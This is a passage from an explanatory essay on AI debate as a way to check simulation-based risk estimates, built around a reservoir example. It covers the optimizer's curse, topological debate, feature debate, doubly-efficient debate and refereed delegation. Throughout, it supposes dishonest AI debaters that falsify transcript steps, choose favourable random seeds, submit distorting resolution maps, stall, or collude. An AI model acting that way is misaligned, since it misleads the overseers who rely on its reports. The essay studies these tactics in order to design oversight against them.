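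### The plan that looks safest

A model can pass all these tests and still fail badly when someone uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose an operator considers 1,000 plans, each with a true overflow risk of 10%, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The model would usually be fairly accurate on a plan chosen at random, and its errors would average out over many plans, but the operator picks the plan that the model rates best.

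| Number of plans compared | Average apparent risk of the safest-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest risk estimate is about 10 − 3.24 × 3, or 0.3%. The plan with that estimate is the one whose risk was most underestimated, and its true risk is still 10%. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85.

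A sceptical operator could discount the apparent gains. If the plans' true risks varied as much as the model's errors do, half of any apparent improvement would be real on average, so the operator should expect a plan with an apparent risk of 4% to have a true risk of about 7%. In the example the true risks don't vary at all, so none of the improvement is real. To know how much to discount, the operator needs an estimate of how much the true risks vary, and the parties could disagree about that too.

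Debaters create the same problem when they choose where to argue. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 20%, so the operator should reject them all. With the same errors, about 48 of the 1,000 plans will appear to be under the 15% limit. A debater who wants the operator to keep the gates shut needs to find only one of these. The opponent can search too, but finding a plan whose risk the model overestimates doesn't correct the error in one whose risk it underestimates. The prime-counting debate didn't have this problem, because the judge could trust the division at the end of any path the debaters chose.

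In both examples, a second model with independent errors would probably expose the mistake, because its estimate for the chosen plan would on average equal the true risk, 10% in the first and 20% in the second. But real models often share errors. Suppose two engineers fit models to alternate years of records, but both assume that the outlet pipe always carries as much water as it does when the reservoir is full. The pipe actually carries less at low levels, so both models will underestimate the risk of plans that rely on it at those levels, and a search will favour those plans.

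In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) measured how large the resulting error can be. They built a simulation, closely based on real data, in which no way of assigning refugees to cities could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. They then chose assignments with a predictive model and estimated the benefit with the standard model-based method, which gave gains of around 60%. Accurate models, random assignment in the historical data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating the policy did not prevent this error. They also examined 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions and found that 53 used a method with this weakness.

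The policies in those papers may still have been useful. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind a refugee-matching scheme, the researchers produced new estimates without a predictive model, and these established gains. Such estimates use past cases in which someone made decisions at random with known odds. The evaluator counts only the cases in which the decision matched the new policy, and gives more weight to those in which that decision was less likely. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization (2025)* proposes choosing policies partly for how clearly their benefit would show up in this kind of evaluation. Using the method for a dam would require a record of random water releases, which few towns would have allowed.

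The engineers can at least test the model on the kind of plan a search produces. They could ask both debaters for the plans that look safest in the model, and try some of them at small scale or in a simulator built on different assumptions. The model's average error on those plans matters much more to the operator than its average error on plans nobody would choose.

### A variable nobody included

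Suppose the parties have used the tests to choose the model in which rain comes in spells, and the operator plans to release 2 units today. The level falls to 4, so an overflow would take three wet days in a row. Under this model the risk is 7.2%, and the plan passes. But a new dam upstream finished filling last month, and its operator is about to release 2 units into the river. With that extra water, two wet days are enough, and the true risk is 17.6%.

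None of the tests would have revealed that the model omits the upstream dam. The dam released nothing while the engineers were collecting their records, so a model without it could fit the held-out seasons, forecast last season correctly and reproduce the wettest years. The program's calculations also lose no water, and the plan is within every range in the table.

A missing variable is easier to find if it changed during the period of the records, because the change leaves a pattern of errors in the model's predictions. The inshore fishers' bad summers, for example, didn't fit the official cod estimates. If the reservoir model underestimates the inflow every August, the engineers can look for something that happens in August. A variable that never changed leaves no such pattern, however many years the records cover.

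The parties could list conditions that stayed constant during the tests, such as "no releases from upstream", and ask the debaters to report any that have changed. A judge can check a claim that somebody has built a dam. But somebody has to think of each condition, and too many things stayed constant to list them all. AI debaters may know enough about the valley to suggest conditions that the engineers would miss, if their developers reward them for doing so. If neither debater mentions the dam, the operator will learn of it only when the water rises after the decision.

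## Setting how detailed the simulation must be

A model can include every relevant variable and still give the wrong answer because the program runs it too coarsely. Suppose the reservoir operator releases only 1 unit today, which lowers the level to 5. The parties use the model in which rain comes in spells, and their program updates the level once a day, at midnight. Two wet days take the level from 5 to 9, so an overflow takes three wet days, and the calculated risk is 7.2%.

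But on a wet day the water piles up behind the dam before it spreads across the lake. The level at the dam rises by 3 by midday and falls by 1 before midnight. A program that updates the level every six hours captures this peak. Two wet days are then enough to cause an overflow, because the second raises the level from 7 to 10. This puts the risk at 17.6%, so under a 15% limit the plan fails with the six-hour time step, though it passes with the longer one.

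The parties can't simply use the finest setting available. Making the cells in a three-dimensional simulation a tenth as wide requires a thousand times as many of them. *AI in a vat* (2025) warns that the resources needed for high-fidelity simulation can heavily restrict the breadth and depth of safety assessments. Somebody has to decide how much detail is enough, and each debater will prefer the setting that favours its side.

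### Letting the debaters choose the resolution

lunatic_at_large, a mathematics undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the theory of debate, proposed a way to use this conflict in *Topological Debate Framework*, posted on 16 January 2025. The post expressly connects debate to guaranteed-safe AI. Work on guaranteed-safe AI would supply the world models and simulators, and the debaters would determine how finely to run them.

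The main example is a new aeroplane whose wings look flimsy. The designer has software that can simulate the aeroplane at any resolution above zero, whether a metre or a nanometre. A resolution of exactly zero is impossible, so the designer adopts a definition under which the real wings will hold if the simulated wings hold at every sufficiently fine resolution, and will snap if the simulated ones snap at every such resolution.

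Nobody has told the designer what "sufficiently fine" means. One debater argues that the wings are safe, and the other argues that they will snap. The designer asks each debater for a resolution beyond which the answer stops changing, and runs the simulation at the finer of the two.

Suppose the simulated wings hold at every resolution of 4 mm or finer, but snap at some coarser ones. The "safe" debater can honestly answer 4 mm. If the "snap" debater answers 10 mm, where the simulated wings snap, the designer uses 4 mm and the wings hold. If it answers 1 mm, the designer uses 1 mm and the wings still hold. No answer helps the "snap" debater, and the designer doesn't need to know that the threshold is 4 mm.

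In the reservoir example, the debater defending the plan might claim that the answer stops changing once the time steps are as short as 24 hours, while its opponent might say they must be as short as six. The operator runs the program with six-hour steps and finds the higher risk.

An honest debater can win this way only if it knows at what level of detail the answer stops changing. The post assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have. For example, an attacker might hide a backdoor in a design that the debater arguing against its safety can't find. lunatic_at_large suggests that this debater could build a second design with its own hidden backdoor and challenge the attacker to find it. If the attacker fails, that shows that not finding a backdoor is weak evidence that a design is safe. But it doesn't show whether the first design has one, and the post offers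 no general solution for debaters with limited computing power.

### Different resolutions in different places

A simulation of an aeroplane's wings doesn't need much detail around the nose. Some software accepts a resolution map, which sets a separate resolution for each part of the object. With such software, each debater submits a map, and the designer merges the two by taking the finer resolution at every point.

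| Part of the aeroplane | "Safe" debater | "Snap" debater | Merged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spar (the main beam inside the wing) | 1 mm | 20 mm | 1 mm |
| Root (where the wing meets the body) | 5 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Nose | 100 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm |

The merged map is at least as fine as both originals everywhere. If the "safe" debater's map is fine enough that no refinement of it changes the answer, the merged simulation must show that the wings are safe.

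lunatic_at_large adds a small reward for coarse maps, so that debaters ask for detail only where it matters. The "safe" debater should then concentrate on the spar, because it is what holds the wing up, and the "snap" debater on the weak root. The designer ends up with a simulation that spends its computing power on the critical parts, without having known in advance which parts those were.

Without a limit on computation, a debater who expects to lose could request nanometre resolution everywhere and make the simulation impossible to run. A limit is easy to set if the computation needed depends only on the number of cells. Each part of the merged map has as many cells as one debater or the other requested, so the total is never more than the two requests added together. A designer who can run a simulation with 100 million cells can therefore allow each debater 50 million. But if the answer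 settles only on maps with more than 50 million cells, the honest debater can no longer submit a map that is sure to win.

The game can also work when many debaters are dishonest. In an example from the post, 50 systems argue for each answer, and 49 of those on the correct side deliberately submit bad maps. The remaining one can still win, because merging all 100 maps gives a refinement of its map. However, the merged simulation could take as much computation as all 100 requests combined, and the protection disappears if all 50 systems on the correct side share a reason to cheat.

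### Why both sides cannot be right

The general version of the game replaces resolution maps with any set of world models that can be ordered by detail. A model $w'$ is a refinement of $w$, written $w' \geq w$, if it is at least as detailed as $w$ in every respect. Any two models must have a common refinement, as two resolution maps do. A set ordered this way is called a directed set. The framework's name comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits, which has a general theory of limits over directed sets. A program $E$ returns 0 or 1 for each model, for example 0 for "snap" and 1 for "safe".

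The true answer is the value $v$ for which

$$\exists w\;\forall w' \geq w:\; E(w') = v.$$

In words, there is some level of detail beyond which every model gives the answer $v$.

Suppose 0 and 1 both satisfied this. Then there is a model $a$ whose refinements all return 0, and a model $b$ whose refinements all return 1. Let $c$ be a common refinement of $a$ and $b$. Then $E(c) = 0$ because $c$ refines $a$, and $E(c) = 1$ because $c$ refines $b$. The program can't return both, so at most one side is right.

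This leaves open whether either side is right, because the answer might keep changing no matter how detailed the model becomes. The post includes a second game to test for that. One debater names a model and an answer, and the other wins if it can name a refinement of the model that gives a different answer. If the second debater can always do so, the simulation never settles on an answer, and the designer should not rely on it.

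Requiring a common refinement also limits what the game can decide. The two reservoir engineers could run their programs in steps of an hour or a minute, but shorter steps would not turn independent wet days into rainy spells. For the original plan with the gates shut, the first program would still return 10.4% and the second 17.6%. The framework lets users rank whole programs by how much they trust them, so that a more trusted program counts as a refinement of a less trusted one. But the users have to supply that ranking, and the engineers disagreed about which program to trust more.

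This game needs only two moves, while ordinary debate can handle harder questions as the number of rounds grows. lunatic_at_large suggests using the game to select a computation and then ordinary debate to check it. An earlier sketch of the idea uses the example of whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. A simulation at nanometre resolution might take ten thousand years, too long even for the debaters. If one debater names a resolution of 1 cm and the other names 1 mm, the computation is fixed at 1 mm, and the judge can settle its result without running all of it.

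### How engineers check a grid

Engineers have an established way to test whether a simulation is fine enough, and it requires no debaters. They run the simulation on successively finer grids and check whether the results settle. For example, they might simulate the stress in the wing spar as a percentage of the stress that would break it.

| Width of the cells | Stress in the spar |
|---|---|
| 4 mm | 106% |
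| 2 mm | 97% |
| 1 mm | 94.75% |

The coarsest grid wrongly predicts that the spar will break. The result falls by 9 points at the first refinement and by 2.25 at the second, a quarter as much. If each further halving also produces a quarter of the previous change, the remaining changes add up to

$$2.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \cdots\right) = \frac{2.25}{4-1} = 0.75,$$

and the result approaches 94%. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation. The grid convergence index, which the engineer Patrick Roache proposed in 1994, multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, usually 1.25 when there are three grids. Here that gives a margin of about 0.9 points, so the spar should hold.

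The engineers get an estimate of the remaining error, while the debate game returns only a yes or no. But the estimate assumes that the results will keep following the same pattern as the grid gets finer. If the drawings include a notch 0.2 mm wide, all three grids may miss it, and the results will then converge on the wrong number. A debater who knows about the notch can ask for a resolution of 0.05 mm just in that area. Debate therefore helps most when the debaters know something about the object that refining the grid uniformly would miss.

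A designer could use both methods by running the merged map, then halving every cell and running it again. If the answer changes from "safe" to "snap", the "safe" debater's claim was false. If a further halving changes it back, the "snap" debater's claim was false too, and the simulation may never settle on an answer. A debater who expects this test has less reason to submit a map that gives its preferred answer only by accident.

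### When a finer simulation is worse

Everything so far assumes that more detail brings the simulation closer to the truth. A commenter on the post doubted this would hold in practice, because settings that look stricter may be systematically less accurate.

In the mildest case, the software fails only at a few isolated resolutions, such as exact powers of 1,000. The proposed remedy is to divide the chosen resolution by a random number between 1 and 10 and run the simulation at the result, so that a debater can't target a resolution where the software fails. This works only if failures are rare among the resolutions this division can produce. If 1% of them give a wrong answer, the majority answer from five independent runs is wrong about once in 100,000 times.

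Resolution maps give a dishonest debater many more options. It can arrange fine and coarse cells in a pattern that distorts the result, and the honest debater may be unable to remove the pattern by using maximum resolution everywhere. The commenter thought the honest debater might add random detail to break up the pattern, so that both maps would look like "alien noise patterns". But if each map is detailed in only a few places and those places don't overlap, merging the maps leaves the dishonest pattern intact. The author thought users could probably detect such a problem but would need a better simulator to prevent it.

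The most serious failure is a simulation that never settles on the right answer. In the author's example, the software miscalculates the stiffness of a material when the cells along a line alternate between large and small. Either debater can exploit this bug, so every "safe" map might have a refinement that returns "snap", and every "snap" map one that returns "safe". In that case, the merged simulation tells the designer nothing about the wings. The author's remedy is to ask users to recognise a valid program, which shifts the difficulty of grounding debate in reality to the users rather than removing it.

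### Revealing one fact at a time

Detail can also mean the number of facts a model takes into account. *Topological Debate Framework* applies its game to networks of linked variables, where one model refines another if it reveals all the variables the other does and more. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already studied a simple debate of this type, called feature debate.

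In a feature debate, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters know all the values, while the judge starts with only a fixed prior over possible worlds. The debaters state their answers and then reveal one feature each per round. They never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. After $N$ rounds, the judge works out the expected answer from the prior and the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

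If the question depends on at most $N$ features, the honest answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. But Kovařík and Carey prove that with $N+1$ relevant features the outcome can be as wrong as possible, and that for some questions the average error is one half on a scale from 0 to 1.

Parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, shows why. Suppose five switches control the dam's gate, and flipping any one opens the gate if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The gate is open when an odd number of switches are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen only four still can't tell whether the gate is more likely to be open or shut, because that depends on the fifth. In a debate of four rounds, neither debater can reveal all five switches alone, and either can refuse to help by revealing irrelevant facts. A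 debater's best answer is a 50% chance that the gate is open, although it is certainly either open or shut.

The judge can do even worse with a different prior. Suppose each switch has a 1% chance of being up, but today all five are up, so the gate is open.

| Switches revealed, all of them up | Judge's probability that the gate is open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 98.0% |
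| 4 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100% |

After four switches the judge is 99% sure of the wrong answer, even though every step of the calculation is correct and the judge has seen 80% of the relevant facts.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the verdict depends heavily on which debater speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the switch example, the last speaker could reverse the verdict by revealing one more switch.

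They also describe questions that favour one side. A debater who claims that all 20 seals on a gate are sound may have to reveal all 20 to a doubtful judge, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, which forces the honest debater to spend a round explaining the fix.

The results are much better if later facts matter less. In another version of the game, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range of the feature's possible values, much as refining a grid does. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, the debate comes close to the truth even when there are infinitely many features. By the calculation in Kovařík and Carey's proof, 55 rounds bring the error below 0.6% of the most the answer could vary. An engineer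 who extrapolates from three grids relies on a similar assumption, that each refinement will matter less than the last. The assumption fails for a parity question, because the last switch matters as much as the first.

Parity is difficult only in some kinds of debate. If Alice may claim that an odd number of 1,000 switches are up, Bob can track down an error by repeatedly halving the set of switches, as in the prime-counting debate, until one switch is left for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result that a judge needs to inspect very few bits relies on debaters making claims like this. Feature debate forbids such claims, and Kovařík and Carey themselves think high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success.

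Halving works for the switches because the judge can reliably see whether a switch is up. When the facts are fuzzier, an argument that depends on every part being right deserves suspicion. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says two thirds of them do, and in fact most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers. Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says exactly 50 do, a single misdescribed paper would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

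The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. An argument from the parity of 1,000 switches would lose under this rule even if it were correct. Alice would need a different argument about the gate, such as one based on a photograph of it.

The judge in a feature debate also treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them, although the debaters choose whatever helps their side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) looks for rules that account for this selection. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or harmed productivity, but has time to check only four historical cases from each of two biased economists. One economist has 32 supporting cases to choose from and the other has 8, so both can produce four.

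In one method, the politician announces a random ranking of everything the economists could submit, then sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked item. If the politician ranks single cases, an economist with 32 cases beats one with 8 cases 80% of the time. If the politician ranks sets of four, the economist with 32 cases wins about 99.8% of the time, because 32 cases form 35,960 such sets and 8 cases form only 70. The ranking has nothing to do with wages, but it favors the side with more evidence, so the method can fail when one fact, such as a new dam upstream, outweighs all the others.

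## Checking a simulation step by step

Once the parties have fixed the program, its inputs and its level of detail, the question has one correct answer. But a judge who can't run the program has to get that answer from two debaters, one of whom may be lying. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives a protocol for this. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, whereas the 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

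In the basic version, Alice writes out the transcript of the whole computation. Bob then points to one step he claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it uses. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

### One path through three days

Suppose the program simulates one run of the three-day plan with the gates shut, using the model in which wet days are independent. Its input includes three random numbers between 0 and 1, and a day is wet if its number is below 0.2. Alice wants the judge to believe that the reservoir does not overflow on this run.

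| Day | Random number | Correct entry | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Level 6 | Level 6 |
| 1 | 0.13 | Wet, level 8 | Dry, level 6 |
| 2 | 0.71 | Dry, level 8 | Dry, level 6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | Wet, level 10 (overflow) | Wet, level 8 |

Alice's entry for day 1 is wrong, because 0.13 is below 0.2. Her later entries follow correctly from the ones before them, although the levels are too low. Bob therefore has to point to day 1. If he pointed to day 3, the judge would see a wet day that raised the level from 6 to 8, and would rule for Alice.

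Alice could have put the error on another day, but she could not have avoided making one, because if the starting level is right and every step follows from the one before, the final level must be right too. No amount of computing power would change this. Bob can find the error by running the program once and comparing his results with hers. An honest Alice also needs only one run, and Bob can't hurt her with a false accusation.

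*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, describes this as making it harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues had left it to experiments to establish whether that condition holds. The proof establishes that it holds for a computation the debaters can write out in steps the judge can check.

The judge's work hardly grows with the length of the run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a bound under which a judge needs to inspect about 43 bits to settle a dispute over a trillion logical operations. Forty of those bits identify the operation Bob disputes, and the other three are the two inputs and the output that Alice claims for it.

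### When the steps are random

The operator wants to know the risk over all possible weather, which a single path doesn't show. For three days, the basic protocol is enough, because Alice can list all eight sequences of wet and dry days in her transcript and calculate the risk from their probabilities. A 120-day season has about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ sequences, which is too many to list. This simple reservoir allows shortcuts, such as combining the sequences that lead to the same level. A detailed simulator may not, and then the program has to sample paths at random.

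If Alice chose the random numbers, she could choose dry weather. The paper's protocol for random computations prevents this by having both debaters choose them. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability of the next result, for instance 0.2 for a wet day.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.35 and 0.78 give 0.13.
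3. The day is wet if this number is no larger than the probability Alice stated.
4. Bob may challenge Alice's probability. The debate then stops, and the judge samples that one step many times. Alice loses if her figure is too far from the observed frequency.

If Bob never challenges, the judge accepts the result of the last step. As long as one debater picks its numbers uniformly at random, the combined numbers are uniformly random, so neither debater can control the weather alone. To keep the numbers secret, the judge can ask a separate copy of each AI system for its number, and neither copy can see the other side's number. The paper calls this cross-examination.

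Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.1 that each day is wet. If nobody objected, this would cut the estimated overflow risk from 10.4% to 2.8%. Bob should challenge her on day 1, and the judge's samples will then give a probability close to 0.2.

The honest side can lose a single debate of this type by chance. The theorem guarantees it at least a 60% chance of winning, provided the program itself gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this minimum to about 99%.

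### How far small errors can move the answer

Sampling can't verify a probability exactly, so Alice can make small errors without being caught, and over a long run these might add up to a large one. The paper therefore requires a limit on their combined effect, expressed as a Lipschitz constant. A program has Lipschitz constant $K$ if changing the probabilities of its random steps by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of its final answer by less than $K\delta$.

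For the reservoir, let $p$ be the probability of a wet day, the same on all three days. The risk of an overflow and its rate of change are

$$r(p) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3, \qquad r'(p) = 6p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.2$ the rate of change is 0.96, so if Alice says 0.21 instead of 0.20, the risk rises by about one percentage point, from 10.4% to 11.4%. The rate is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 1.5, so $K = 1.5$ is a safe choice whatever the true probability is.

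A debate about a single three-day run can't settle whether the risk is below 15%. The protocol separates programs that return "yes" at least two thirds of the time from those that do so at most one third of the time, and an overflow is unlikely in both rain models. The parties need a larger program that simulates 100 runs and returns "acceptable" if fewer than 15 overflow. It would return "acceptable" about 90% of the time if wet days are independent and about 21% of the time if rain comes in spells, so the protocol can distinguish the two models. But this program is more sensitive to errors in $p$, and its $K$ is about 12.5.

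The paper sets $d = 150K$, rounded up to a whole number. When Bob challenges a probability, the judge draws $192\,d^2 \log 100$ samples and rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the observed frequency by $1/(4d)$ or more. The logarithm is natural, because the proof uses it to cancel an exponential and limit the chance of a misleading sample to 1 in 50.

| Program | $K$ | $d$ | Largest error allowed | Samples for one challenge |
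|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number case | 1 | 150 | 0.0017 | 19.9 million |
| One three-day run | 1.5 | 225 | 0.0011 | 44.8 million |
| 100 runs with a 15% limit | 12.5 | 1,875 | 0.00013 | 3.1 billion |

These figures are more conservative than necessary. With $K = 1$ and a true probability of 0.2, a normal approximation gives the same 1 in 50 with about 1.2 million samples. The researchers also checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries when measuring the resources used.

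Even with more carefully chosen constants, the number of samples grows with the square of $K$, and $K$ can be as large as roughly $T$ for a program with $T$ steps. The protocol saves the judge work only if $K$ is much smaller than the square root of $T$.

### A human or a simulator as the oracle

The oracle in the paper is mainly meant to be human judgement. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves one out because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the AI system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

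With $K = 1$, "close enough" means within 0.17 percentage points, and the judge needs about 20 million ratings. A person who gave one rating every ten seconds without sleeping would take more than six years. In practice, a developer would have to accept a much looser check than the theorem requires.

A simulator makes these numbers manageable, because a computer can draw 20 million wet or dry days in about a second and 3.1 billion in minutes. The paper's definition of an oracle already allows sources other than people, such as sensors and the outputs of other software.

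Using a simulator also removes one of the paper's more doubtful assumptions, that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on every question. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems. If the oracle is a program, both debaters can run it and see what it returns.

Often the judge doesn't need to sample. In the reservoir program, the probability 0.2 is written in the code, so the judge can settle a challenge by reading one line. Sampling is necessary only if a step is a black box, such as a neural network that generates weather without outputting any probabilities.

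The parties can also make the whole random computation deterministic. Programs usually get their random numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If the debaters draw the seed jointly, Alice can write out a million simulated runs, and the judge can use the basic protocol to check one day in one of them. With a million runs, the standard error of the estimated 10.4% risk is only 0.03 percentage points.

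Neither side should pick the seed alone. Suppose the parties use the model in which rain comes in spells, where the plan should fail. With 100 runs, about one seed in five still makes the plan look acceptable, so a debater free to choose would find such a seed after about five attempts.

However, a sample from the model is evidence only about the model. To check the same challenge against the real valley, the judge would need 20 million days of weather, or about 54,000 years. Agreeing on a model gives the parties an oracle they can query as often as the theorem requires, but only their earlier testing connects its answers to the real valley.

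### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists developed a very similar protocol for people who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client with a weak computer who sends the same task to several servers. The client is guaranteed the correct answer if at least one server is honest. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, they named such protocols after the referee who settles disagreements between the servers.

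If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step at which they diverge. The referee finds it by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as in the prime-counting debate, comparing the two servers' states at the midpoint each time. Finding one step among a trillion takes about 40 rounds, since $2^{40}$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. The referee then carries out that step to check the servers' results, at least one of which must be wrong.

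The doubly-efficient debate paper also includes a halving protocol, but its judge reads the program's full state in every round. This is hard when the state is the water in a billion cells rather than the level of one reservoir. Refereed delegation avoids this problem with hashes, which are short strings computed from large files, so the referee compares a few dozen characters instead of a billion numbers. Changing one digit of the state changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different states with the same hash.

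Blockchains use the same idea. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep by repeating one another's work, which makes long computations on it expensive. An "optimistic rollup" does the work elsewhere and posts the result, which stands unless somebody disputes it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) names Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism as systems built on this idea. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* gives protocols in which the referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

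Verde applies refereed delegation to the training and use of neural networks. The servers save their state at intervals during training and send hashes of it to the referee, who finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The servers rerun that interval, saving more often, until they narrow the dispute to one training step. They then compare hashes within that step to narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the network.

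Arun and colleagues split the run into up to about 100 intervals per round instead of halving it, because exchanging that many hashes at once is quicker than going through many rounds. With 100 intervals per round, six rounds would be enough for a trillion steps. Each server would also rerun only about 1% of its work, but the saved states for a network with eight billion parameters take up a few terabytes.

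The referee can settle some disputes without calculating anything. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can look it up in the agreed description of the network. If they disagree about an operation's input, the referee can trace that input back to the saved state or to an earlier operation they agreed on. Disputes about the reservoir program would divide the same way, into what the program's next step is, what the level was the day before, and whether 6 plus 2 is 8.

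### Arithmetic that two computers can repeat

The search for the first difference works only if honest parties always get identical results. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer might keep only three significant digits. The reservoir stands at 9.99, and two streams each add 0.004. If the computer adds the streams one at a time, each sum rounds back to 9.99 and the dam doesn't overflow. If it adds the streams together first, the total is 9.998, which rounds to 10.0, and the dam overflows.

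Real computers keep more digits, but they still round. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of processors, and different chips split them differently, so their rounding errors can differ. Two honest debaters could therefore report different levels, and the referee would wrongly conclude that one of them had cheated.

Small differences can add up. If the referee allowed an error of 0.001 per step, a dishonest debater could push every step in the same direction and raise the level from 6 to 10 in 4,000 steps.

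Arun and colleagues instead wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. This gives up some parallel work, so training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one large chip and 374% longer on a smaller one. The library also worked only on single chips, whereas developers train modern networks on many at once. In a reservoir simulation, the parties would not need a fixed order if they counted water in whole litres, because computers add whole numbers exactly in any order.

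Reproducible arithmetic also keeps chaos from spoiling the check. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow quickly. If they double every simulated day, a difference of 0.000000001 grows to about 1 in 30 days. Without reproducible arithmetic, two honest debaters whose computers rounded differently would soon predict completely different weather, and the judge would learn nothing by comparing their results.

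If Alice's and Bob's computers round identically, honest runs of the same simulation agree to the last digit, however long they are. Suppose Alice secretly changes the ninth decimal on day 5. By day 40 her weather may look nothing like Bob's, but Bob doesn't have to explain that difference, because their hashes first differ on day 5 and the judge can redo that one step from a state both accept.

Even a perfectly executed run may be a bad forecast, because the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can measure its real state to nine decimal places. The parties can allow for this by running the program from many slightly different starting states and debating the share of runs that end in an overflow.

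### Whether the judge needs a second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They look for ways a single untrusted system can convince the judge by itself.

For a fully explicit program, interactive proofs have for decades let one powerful party prove the result of a computation to a much weaker one. These methods do not carry over to computations that consult a black box such as human judgement, so researchers turned to debate. Replacing the black box with a simulator whose code everyone can read removes the main theoretical reason for having a second debater check the run.

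The remaining reason is the amount of computing required. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program itself. At that rate, proving a one-hour simulation would take more than a year of computing. Refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much computing as the original run, including the second server's work.

Chen and colleagues offer single-prover methods for programs in which some steps must remain black boxes, answered by an oracle. The methods apply when a small share of wrong oracle replies would not change the program's answer. If changing the answer requires falsifying more than 1% of the replies, 300 random checks would catch a system that does so about 95% of the time. The protocols also have to ensure that the system asked the oracle the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier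 replies.

Checking a run requires much less intelligence than the other parts of the scheme. Bob doesn't need to persuade anybody, and a short script that reruns the program and reports the first difference would do his job. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 on whether debate makes weaker judges more accurate. Those experiments matter more for choosing a model or looking for its faults than for checking a run.

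Rerunning the program also can't expose an error both sides share. Arun and colleagues warn that the servers should be unlikely to collude, or to suffer related faults from, for example, using the same data centre. Two debaters could similarly rely on the same faulty compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. They would then report the same wrong risk, and since they agreed, the judge would never check a step. The operator can reduce this danger by having the debaters use compilers written by different people.

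## Checking a simulation too large to write out

To check a run step by step, somebody has to run the whole simulation. Alice writes the transcript or stores hashes of it, and Bob repeats her work to find where his results differ from hers. Some simulations are too large for this. Suppose a model of the valley has a billion cells and updates each one every second through a 120-day wet season. A single run takes about ten million billion updates, and recording them at eight bytes each would take 83 million gigabytes. The operator would need many such runs to estimate a risk.

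The debaters may still have good reason to believe a particular answer. An AI system that has studied thousands of smaller simulations might recognise a season that ends in a flood without doing the full calculation, as an experienced engineer might. Alice can then split her claim about the season into claims about parts of the valley. Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

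The prime-counting debate worked this way, but Bob could count the primes in each half himself, so he always knew which half to challenge. If the debaters can't calculate the parts, Bob may not know which one to challenge.

### A flaw that nobody can find

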